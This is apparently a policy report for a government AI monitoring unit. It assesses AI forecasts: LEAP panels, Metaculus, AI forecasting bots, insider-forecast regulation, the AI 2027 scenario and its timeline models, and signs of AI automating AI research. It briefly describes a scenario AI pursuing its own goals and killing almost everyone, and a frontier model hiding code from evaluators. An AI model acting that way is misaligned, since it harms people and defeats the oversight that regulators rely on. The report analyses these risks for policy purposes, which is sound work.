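*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts, alongside 60 superforecasters and some 1,400 members of the American public. Not everyone answers every monthly round, and LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. Economists and policy researchers made up 57% of these experts, so the "median expert" in LEAP's results may well be someone who has never trained a model. Some of the superforecasters earned the title in a tournament run by the American intelligence agencies, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

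Many of the questions have an answer that anyone can look up later, such as the best score on a named benchmark by the end of 2026. For some of the others, the institute asks panellists to predict what the panel itself will say. For example, it asks how likely it is that more than half of the panellists will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. This gives the question a definite answer and lets the institute reward accuracy, but the question is easy to misread.

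The Forecasting Research Institute misread one of its survey results. It had asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", and the average answer was 23%. According to the comments under its *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected itself after readers objected. The average can't be read as a probability, because someone certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as someone who sees a 23% chance that everybody will. A unit that quotes a survey should include the question's wording alongside the number.

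LEAP usually reports the median of each group's answers, which limits the effect of a few extreme answers but hides disagreement. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and the rest from differences between people. If so, a minister who treats a typical expert's range as the whole panel's will understate its width by about 30%.

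### The survey of April and May 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the results of LEAP's eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Respondents forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026 and, in a separate question, when a model would reach eight hours. The longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The third and fourth columns below are calculated from the end-of-2026 forecasts.

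| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | Implied doubling time | Eight hours at that pace | Median date given for eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 216 days | September 2027 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 209 days | September 2027 | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 255 days | December 2027 | 2037 |

All three groups expected slower growth than METR's most cautious trend, a doubling every 196 days, which would have given 3.7 hours. A doubling every four months would have given more than six hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. This already exceeded the public's forecast for the whole year and was less than half an hour below the other two groups' forecasts.

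The experts' two answers are also hard to reconcile. At the pace they expected for 2026, models would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert said 2030. Experts may expect progress to slow, and some have good reasons to. Or they may have answered one question by looking at a chart and the other by picking a year that sounded reasonable. The superforecasters' two answers were much more consistent.

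The first question closes on 31 December 2026. Settling it may be awkward because METR could not get a reliable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in June and changed its tasks in November. Anyone writing a question about a benchmark should say which version counts and how the question will be settled if the benchmark changes.

On AGI, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it exists before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. News reports tend to quote 2050 alone, without the condition. Multiplying the two answers gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and the chance passes 50% only in the late 2050s. (This mixes the medians of two questions, so no single expert need hold that view.)

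LEAP's strict definition of AGI explains much of its late date. The system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser definition, systems that match humans at most economically useful cognitive work, and finds 2030 to 2040 plausible. The two forecasts may therefore be closer than their dates suggest. LEAP's date is of little use to a government planning for disruption to jobs, because a model that beat ordinary professionals in half of all office occupations would already cause such disruption while falling far short of LEAP's definition.

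A unit can learn more from changes in a panel's answers over time than from any one date. In the summer of 2025, and again nine months later, LEAP asked how AI would rank by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technologies, where 7 is the most important of a decade, like credit cards, and 8 the most important of a century, like electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed. Superforecasters used to be more sceptical than experts. In the spring of 2026 they still expected slightly less impact by 2040, but they gave earlier dates than experts for both AGI and the eight-hour horizon.

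### How earlier forecasts turned out

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

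The forecast did miss, but the benchmark exaggerates by how much. As a reader points out in a comment under the post, the test had only 15 problems. When LEAP asked the question, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, a score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%, so the median expert could have been close to right about 2026 and unlucky in the test. The forecast for 2030 is harder to defend however one reads the score.

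Older forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the institute gathered 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for a tournament on existential risk, which included questions about AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%, according to posts by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters' Brier score on this question was about 0.95 and the experts' was about 0.84, where lower is better and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One miss proves little, because events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 2.3% should still happen about once in 43 times. But both groups also underestimated progress on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY, which cover mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

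This bias is hard to correct for. In the older review that the Ada Lovelace Institute cited, Metaculus forecasters had made the opposite error, so moving every panel forecast a year earlier would have made those forecasts worse. The recent errors also come mostly from forecasts of benchmark scores, which developers try to raise. Experts could underestimate progress on benchmarks and still expect effects on hiring or cybercrime too early.

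LEAP's longer-term questions will take years to score. The median expert in the panel's white paper gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. That forecast may also prove too cautious, since by August 2026 *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that language models were already solving important open problems. Later rounds have moved further towards questions that a unit could not check soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts of a ten-year rise in life expectancy if AI advances rapidly. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* is more useful to a monitoring unit, as it includes a question on when a major government would restrict the release of a model.

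### Metaculus and the date that moved backwards

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, which combines the answers into a community prediction. One of its best-known questions is when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear. In late July 2026 the community's median forecast was August 2028, later than it had been in 2025, although models had improved on almost every benchmark in between.

The wording probably accounts for part of this. To settle the question, one system has to pass a fixed set of tests chosen years ago, including a chatbot contest modelled on Alan Turing's test and the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The contest no longer takes place, and developers gain nothing commercially from the game. The forecast date therefore depends on when somebody will bother to run the tests as well as when a system could pass them.

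Dates like this also drift as time passes. If forecasters always think an event is about two years off, the date moves back a year every year without anyone becoming more pessimistic. The crowd changes too, since people who expected the event sooner may lose interest when it fails to happen. Some forecasters may also have concluded that the missing abilities are harder than they thought. The community's median doesn't separate these causes, though the comments under the question sometimes help. A unit would learn more by asking forecasters its own question about how likely the event is by a fixed date, because that probability should fall as the deadline approaches without the event happening.

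### Governments that ran their own forecasts

Officials often make forecasts about AI, but seldom ones that anyone could score. Negele and colleagues quote the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, who said in 2025 that the Commission had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it "already next year". The year 2026 is nearly over, but nobody can tell whether she was right because she didn't say what would count as approaching human reasoning.

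IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, tried to do better. From 2011 to 2015 it ran a tournament called ACE, in which research teams competed to forecast hundreds of geopolitical events. Tetlock's team won so clearly that IARPA stopped funding the others after two years. Its main findings were that about an hour of training in probability helped, that people forecast better in teams, and that a weighted average favouring the best forecasters beat a simple one. All three are easy to copy. The tournament changed the study of forecasting considerably and supplied some of LEAP's panellists. It had less effect on the intelligence agencies, which closed their internal prediction market in 2020.

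The same year, Britain's Cabinet Office opened Cosmic Bazaar, a closed website where officials forecast world events and can see how well they did. More than a thousand people from across government joined in its first year. A closed site lets officials ask questions that would be embarrassing in public, such as whether an ally will keep its word. It also lets a government find out which of its staff forecast well, whatever their rank. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, run by an American think tank, asks the public to forecast questions that interest policymakers. Any government can read its forecasts for free, and the institute behind LEAP draws on the initiative for some of the questions it uses to test AI systems.

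A small country would struggle to find enough forecasters for its own prediction platform, since a group of, say, ten officials would be too small. It could instead add its questions to an allied government's platform or pay for forecasts. Hindustan Times reports that a human superforecast costs more than $10,000 and takes a week's work. At that price, thirty questions a year would cost over $300,000, which is probably more than a small unit should spend on forecasts it might get from an AI system for a few dollars.

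### AI systems as forecasters

In October 2025, superforecasters still forecast slightly better than the best language models. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need another 10 to 15 years to catch up, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. Cowen's estimate looks closer, since the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters.

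The comparison comes from ForecastBench, the institute's running test of AI forecasters. Half its questions are generated automatically from data series, such as share prices or counts of armed clashes. The other half come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, and often concern one-off events that call for more judgement. The institute converts Brier scores to a scale on which coin-flip guesses score 50% and perfect foresight scores 100%, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. Harford gives superforecasters 68.9%, the best specialised AI system 68.8% and the general public 62.8%. Language models without special preparation scored a little over 61%.

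The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes the leading specialised system, from the company Cassi AI. The system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, discards what is out of date, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that ordinary models are only about six months behind such systems.

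The institute concedes a weakness in the claim of parity. It last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024, so they and today's systems have not forecast the same events. The institute adjusts for this statistically, but the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that forecasts from 2024 can't show whether superforecasters or today's systems are better. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells human forecasts, but its criticism of the baseline is right. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

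Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, points out that ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price on its market questions, so an entrant could do well by copying it. Of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard in August, 442 did worse than the price they had been given, and none reliably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. A system that matches superforecasters on these questions may therefore have learned little more than not to adjust a good price. A monitoring unit mostly needs forecasts on questions that have no market, and ForecastBench is less informative about those.

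Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions at the same time. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the latest gap at 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points, so a unit that buys AI forecasts should use only a few good systems.

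On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four start-ups with more than $15 million of funding between them. Any unit with one competent programmer could commit that much time and money. But the human entrants were not the world's best, and the questions closed within four months. Good AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test them over several years.

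Developers try to get round this by testing a bot on past events, after cutting off its access to later news. They can repeat such a test as often as they like, which is impossible with a human forecaster. *AI forecasting in 2026* is sceptical of claims of superhuman accuracy based on this method, because information about the outcome often leaks into the test. A seller's past record should count for little unless the seller published the forecasts before the events.

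Governments most need conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if they take a particular action, such as whether attacks on hospitals will fall if they replace old systems. This is also the least tested forecasting skill. About a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, according to Astral Codex Ten. Researchers there think the systems have improved but remain behind the best superforecasters. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead officials about the effect of acting, because hospitals that replace old systems may also have more money and better staff, and so have fewer attacks for other reasons.

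### Forecasts from inside a developer

Outside forecasters, human or machine, still have only public information. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that a government agency or its contractor run several AI forecasting models with read-only access to every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes. The models would continually estimate the probability of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the developer went ahead with its plans. If the probability passed a set level, regulators would step in, most naturally with a pause, which they would lift once the probability had fallen for long enough.

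Abaluck insists that a forecasting question specify the condition, the outcome, the deadline, the place and the model's role in the outcome. He gives this example: if OpenAI deploys a future GPT-7 by June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards, will an incident to which the model substantially contributes kill at least a million people anywhere by June 2029? Any unit could use this template for its own questions, most of which would concern less severe outcomes.

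The forecasting models would run on machines cut off from the internet to protect trade secrets, and would release only probabilities, along with sealed explanations for the regulator. Developers wouldn't know which models were evaluating them, which would make collusion harder. Abaluck would also punish companies that hid information, with criminal liability in serious cases. He admits that a frontier model might hide code from the evaluators and that nobody could entirely prevent this.

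Checking the forecasts is the greatest difficulty, because disasters happen too rarely to score them. If the true chance of an event is p and a forecaster says q, the error adds (q − p)² to the expected Brier score. A forecaster who says 0.1% when the truth is 1% understates the risk tenfold, but the added penalty averages less than 0.0001, too little to show in a real record. Abaluck proposes first testing the models on more common events, such as release dates, benchmark scores of unreleased models and small security failures, and relying on them only if they beat superforecasters. This would show whether inside information helps, though good forecasts of release dates are weak evidence that a model can forecast catastrophes.

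A country without a frontier developer could not impose any of this, but it could ask for a small part. A developer that refuses to describe its next model might agree to let an evaluator publish a single probability, such as the chance that the developer will release a model above a given cyber score within six months. Competitors would learn little from the number, and the unit could score the forecast once the six months had passed.

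### Judgement beside the trend

Only one LEAP question, on METR's 80% horizon, can be compared directly with a fitted trend, and even the slowest trend did slightly better than the experts. Where several years of measurements exist, a unit should start from the trend, ask forecasters what would change it, and adjust it only if they can name a reason. LEAP's panellists have written 1.7 million words explaining their forecasts, and a unit may find these explanations more useful than the median forecasts.

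Judgement is more valuable where there is no data series to extend, such as in forecasting whether a government will block a release or a company will delay one. It also helps connect a measurement with its consequences. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how much AI research would speed up if models reached several hypothetical test results. Eighteen people can't settle that question, but the method suits a small unit well. For example, the unit can ask a dozen specialists in March what a certain test score would mean for the country's hospitals, and have an answer ready if a model gets that score in June.

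Forecasters do badly when the relevant facts are private. No panel could have forecast the break-in at the Medicare portal from what was public in early June 2026, except as one of many things that might go wrong somewhere. Forecasters also make the same mistakes as one another. If most of a panel reads the same commentators and watches the same charts, adding a hundred members will make its median steadier but not more accurate.

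Harford doubts that people should stop making their own forecasts even if AI forecasts were accurate, because much of the value lies in making officials and experts think through what they don't expect. He adds that Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes found that taking part in forecasting tournaments reduced political polarisation. A small unit will be tempted to replace its own forecasts with cheap AI ones, but it can keep that benefit by having its staff write down their probabilities before they look at the AI's.

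## AI 2027: forecasting a speed-up when AI does AI research

Extending a trend works as long as whatever drives it keeps growing at the same rate. This may soon stop being true of AI, because its progress depends on skilled research labour and AI systems have begun to supply some of that labour. If each model helps its makers build the next one faster, doubling times will shrink, and a forecast that assumes a fixed doubling time will underestimate progress by a growing margin.

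The best-known attempt to forecast such a speed-up is AI 2027, a dated scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a research group. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. His co-author Eli Lifland retells the story in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview. In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.5 times as fast at a fictional company, OpenBrain, by early 2026. In early 2027 the company comes close to automating all its coding, and China steals its model. Within about a year, OpenBrain's AI is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The AI shows signs of having its own goals, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. If they race on, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In a second ending, they slow down for a few months and it works, though they can't be sure beforehand that it will.

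A monitoring unit will get more use from the part of the story before the vote and from the numerical model the group has since built.

### How the loop works

*AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why METR's time-horizon trend could speed up or slow down. Growth in chips, investment and staff may slow, which would slow the trend. AI that helps with research would speed it up. The third reason is that if AI systems will one day outperform humans at tasks of any length, their time horizon will then be infinite, and a trend with a fixed doubling time never reaches infinity. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore expect each doubling to come somewhat more easily than the last, even if AI doesn't help with research.

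The model follows these steps:

1. Human researchers, AI agents and chips for running experiments together produce research.
2. Research improves training methods. Multiplying a model's training compute by this improvement gives its "effective compute", roughly the compute that the old methods would have needed for the same result.
3. More effective compute gives a more capable model, which does more of the developer's coding.
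4. Eventually the model becomes an "automated coder", which can replace a developer's entire coding staff.
5. The model also gets better at "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Once its taste matches the best human researcher's, it can do all the research itself.
6. The AI's work adds to the research in step 1, and the loop starts again.

Two things slow the loop down. Good ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more research than the last. Experiments also need chips, so even a developer with a million AI coders would have to wait for its experiments to finish. Once AI does all the research, a continued speed-up depends on its research taste improving faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find.

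The table shows how much depends on the answer. It assumes that the first doubling of AI's research speed-up takes six months. In the first case, each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last, as the original AI 2027 model implied. In the second, each takes 1.2 times as long, which is the newer model's median if only taste improves.

| Doubling | Growing loop: months taken | Total | Fading loop: months taken | Total |
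|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2nd | 4.2 | 10.2 | 7.2 | 13.2 |
| 3rd | 2.9 | 13.1 | 8.6 | 21.8 |
| 4th | 2.1 | 15.2 | 10.4 | 32.2 |
| 5th | 1.4 | 16.6 | 12.4 | 44.6 |

Five doublings make research 32 times as fast as at the start. The growing loop reaches that speed in under a year and a half. Mathematically, it would complete infinitely many doublings within 20 months, but in practice something would stop it, at the very least the time needed to train each new AI model, which the group added to its forecasting model in 2026. The fading loop takes almost four years to complete five doublings and would take about 13 years to complete ten. AI still helps in that case, but the acceleration dies out.

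Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. The doublings get faster in 38% of the group's simulations, and in 17% progress accelerates at least as sharply as in the original model. More chips would also speed up progress even if each doubling took longer than the last. Lifland estimated a 30% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence, an AI far beyond the best humans at nearly everything, within one year and a 60% chance within three.

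### A simpler model

Much of the AI Futures Model rests on guesses. Thomas Kwa counts 33 parameters in it in his METR research note, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). He found that changing one of them, which sets how much easier each doubling of the time horizon gets, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. A government that plans around either date is therefore relying on a guess about that parameter.

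Kwa's own model has eight parameters and makes no use of time horizons. Its central quantity is f, the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. He assumes that AI does these tasks so quickly that they never hold anything up, and that people spend all their time on the rest. Research labour then goes further by a factor of:

1 / (1 − f)

Automating half the tasks doubles the effective labour, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. Research output grows much less, because it also depends on compute. At the midpoint of Kwa's ranges, output is proportional to labour raised to the power of about 0.2. With compute held fixed, automating half the tasks would raise output by 16%, and automating 99% would multiply it by about 2.6.

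This is why compute growth affects research output more than labour growth does in his simulations. It also means tracking data centres remains useful once AI does much of the research, since a developer short of chips would gain far less from automated researchers than one with plenty.

The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032. Kwa thinks that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. He spent about 15 hours on the work and puts little weight on the exact date, though the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, cites the date as an estimate by METR. He also doubts that anyone can test such a model on past data, because AI did so little AI research before 2025. Forecasters can at least test a fitted trend this way, by checking whether it would have predicted last year's results.

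### How the scenario has held up

AI 2027 contained many predictions that anyone could check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the predictions for 2025 with what happened and concluded that progress was running at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace.

AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. In the scenario, OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months, but Lifland and Kokotajlo put the real lead among the top American companies at two months or less.

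The worst score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research, which the whole scenario depends on. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, the AI 2027 group says this was mostly because it had revised its estimate of the starting level. It had concluded that AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than it had assumed when it wrote the scenario.

The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Weighting each category equally gives 58% to 66%, while weighting each prediction equally gives 75% or 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who were assessing their own forecasts, prefer the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute. This choice is reasonable, and it makes their forecasts look less accurate.

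Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to 70–90% in their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Some of the rise may come from the grading, since they had dropped several older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. They also admitted to clear misses. In the scenario, for example, China's government had pooled its companies' AI projects by mid-2026, but they saw no sign of this.

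They then use the pace to predict when the automated coder will arrive. In the scenario it arrives at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, it would take 28 months and arrive around August 2027. At 65% it would arrive in December 2027, and at 90% in March 2027.

A weakness of this calculation is that the graded predictions cover a period in which the group expected AI to help only a little with research, so they mostly test how well the group extended ordinary trends. The scenario's boldest claim is about what happens after coding is automated, and it is too early to grade any prediction about that.

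### Why the dates moved

In December 2025 the group replaced its original model, and the median date for full coding automation moved three to five years later. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute this mainly to changes in the model rather than new evidence about AI. About two years of a five-year shift came from expecting less help from AI before it could do all the coding. The old model had left out the growing difficulty of research, and a programming error had exaggerated the early speed-up. Slower growth in chips and staff added about a year, and so did counting the compute that experiments use. Revised estimates of other parameters accounted for the rest.

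Several newspapers made the shift look larger than it was by comparing the old most likely year with the new median, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Even within a single forecast, the most likely year comes well before the median if the forecaster thinks something will probably happen soon but might take decades.

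Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had kept to the fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

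A plain trend shows the effect of these two assumptions. Opus 4.6 had an 80% time horizon of about 70 minutes in February 2026, and a working year is about 2,000 hours.

| Horizon needed | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 working years | October 2031 | March 2030 |
| 1 working year | January 2031 | September 2029 |

The shorter doubling time brings the date forward by well over a year, and the lower requirement brings it forward by six to nine months. Only the doubling time was revised using measurements; the new requirement was a judgement about how good one model seemed. Even the earliest date in the table is more than a year after Kokotajlo's median, because his forecast also includes AI speeding up AI research and his expectation that doublings will get easier.

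The August update hardly changed the dates, but it added two methods that don't use a required time horizon. One extrapolates developers' revenue. The other, which the group prefers, extrapolates "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 and that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months. He thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

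But the present uplift is very uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because AI enthusiasts were less willing to take part. An April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. The same calculation gives spring 2030 with an uplift of 1.04 and September 2027 with an uplift of 4.

Lifland and colleagues find it encouraging that all three methods give similar dates, but the agreement would be more encouraging if different people had chosen the inputs. They concede that they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland looked at the results of the simple uplift model before choosing his values. He and Kokotajlo also have not converged. When a reader of the August update pointed out this lack of convergence, one of the authors agreed that it was a growing worry.

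The update also redefined the dates as estimates of when each milestone would arrive if developers went as fast as they technically could, with no government or company deliberately slowing down. Anyone who quotes these dates should include that condition, because OpenAI has paused training more than once this year. The AI Futures Project had published no newer forecast by late November, according to its list of posts.

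### What a dated story is good for

A median year for AGI gives a government almost nothing to check, because no event in 2027 will clearly disprove a panel's forecast of 2050. A scenario contains dozens of claims about what will happen before then, so readers can find out within months whether events are following it and roughly how fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo describe this as a forecasting method in its own right, in which forecasters write a detailed trajectory, wait, compare it with reality and adjust the dates.

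A scenario also describes how people might act. In AI 2027, the government gets involved partly because OpenBrain doesn't want officials to discover later that it hid its most capable models from them. An official reading this can ask who would call whom in her own country. Writing a scenario can be informative too. Lifland says the team tried for some time to write a good ending that didn't depend on solving the safety problem in two or three months, but couldn't make one seem realistic.

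Kokotajlo had published an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that he got nearly all of it right. The post's author helped write AI 2027, so this is a friendly review, but it does list errors in both directions. For example, AI beat humans at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than Kokotajlo had predicted, and the surge of AI propaganda he expected didn't come.

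The standard objection to a detailed scenario is that detail makes it more convincing but less likely to be true. If a scenario contains ten independent details that are each 80% likely, the chance that all ten come true is about 11%. Lifland accepts this. He recalls giving the AI's goals in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right, and the team chose them because it had to write something down.

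Leaving out unlikely events doesn't solve the problem. Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. It probably won't happen in any given month, but the chance of it happening at least once in two years is 52%. A scenario built from the most likely event at every step would therefore include too few extraordinary events, and he thinks AI 2027 probably did.

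The title did the most damage, because most people will remember the year and forget the caveats. 2027 was the lead author's median when the team started writing, but his median had already moved later by the time of publication. A unit that writes scenarios for ministers should keep the year out of the title, attach a probability to each main claim, and write at least two scenarios in which AI advances at different speeds.

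### Signs that the loop has started

Most of the evidence on AI doing AI research comes from the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each piece of work, so the figure would be too high if those models overrated Claude's role. If the same models did the rating throughout and made the same errors, the increase is better evidence than the 26% figure itself.

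Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it implies only a modest speed-up. If it measures shares of working time and Claude does its part instantly, people still have to do the other 74%. By Kwa's formula, effective research labour then rises by a factor of 1.35, and output rises by less because compute is limited. The trend still deserves attention because the same calculation at 90% gives a factor of ten.

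The share of code that models write is a weaker signal. Anthropic's figure passed 80% in May 2026, but it doesn't show how long people spent on instructions and review, or whether the code was useful. It also can't rise above 100%, so it stops being informative as automation becomes more complete. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) suggests watching it alongside the length of research task that agents can complete and what technical staff say about how much the agents help.

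OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-specified research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people choose the priorities. OpenAI set this goal, and it also did the measurements and judged that it had met the goal. By its own figures, a person still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. The system can evidently do such tasks, but people can't yet rely on it to do them unsupervised.

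Staff surveys measure the speed-up more directly, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. In METR's randomised trial of early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took longer when they were allowed to use AI. Anthropic's surveys are also hard to compare, because the 1.25 estimate from autumn 2025 was a median among heavy users of its coding software, while the later figure of 4 was a different kind of average. Kokotajlo would prefer a good uplift study every six months to any other data for forecasting.

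Research taste is even harder to measure. The Institute for Progress describes an experiment on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97% and two human researchers improved it by 23%, in five to seven days. Two people are a very small comparison group, and Anthropic ran the test. Lifland and colleagues also mention early results from P-Zero Research, unpublished as of August, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers.

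### Signs that it hasn't

If AI were already greatly speeding up research, new models should be improving faster. As of August 2026, Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up, according to the Institute for Progress. METR found a faster rise in Anthropic's own index. This is the best evidence of a speed-up, but it doesn't establish the cause, because Anthropic also acquired much more computing power over the same period. Anthropic itself has reported no sustained twofold acceleration.

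Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. That reading fits the 80% time horizon (the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time) much better than the 50% one. But a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research could start at the 50% standard. A company might gain a lot from an agent that is right half the time, if someone can tell which results are wrong and the company can easily discard them.

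Agents seem to struggle to tell good research from bad. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A check with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two papers are a small sample, and researchers may judge work that competes with their own harshly. Still, the result fits the AI Futures Model's distinction between coding, which models now do well, and research taste, in which they may be weaker.

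The evidence suggests that AI is speeding up parts of AI research, but does not show that a self-sustaining loop has begun. In the early months, a loop that is about to grow would look almost the same as one that is about to fade. In the table above, the two are only three months apart after the second doubling, which is less than the error in any of these measurements. A unit is therefore unlikely to recognise the start of a growing loop from public data, and should look for evidence from inside the companies.

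### Giving governments sight of the work

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the American government to help build the means to "pace" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress examined their case and found that companies are indeed automating more of their research, but that nobody knows how much faster this will make progress. It wants five kinds of information to become public:

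- general measures of AI capability and of what drives it, such as how much models gain from more reinforcement learning;
- how well models do the particular tasks that make up AI research;
- how far each company has automated its own research, including how often people review the work and how much better its internal models are than its public ones;
- how companies manage the risks, and what has gone wrong;
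- the documents that describe how each company wants its models to behave.

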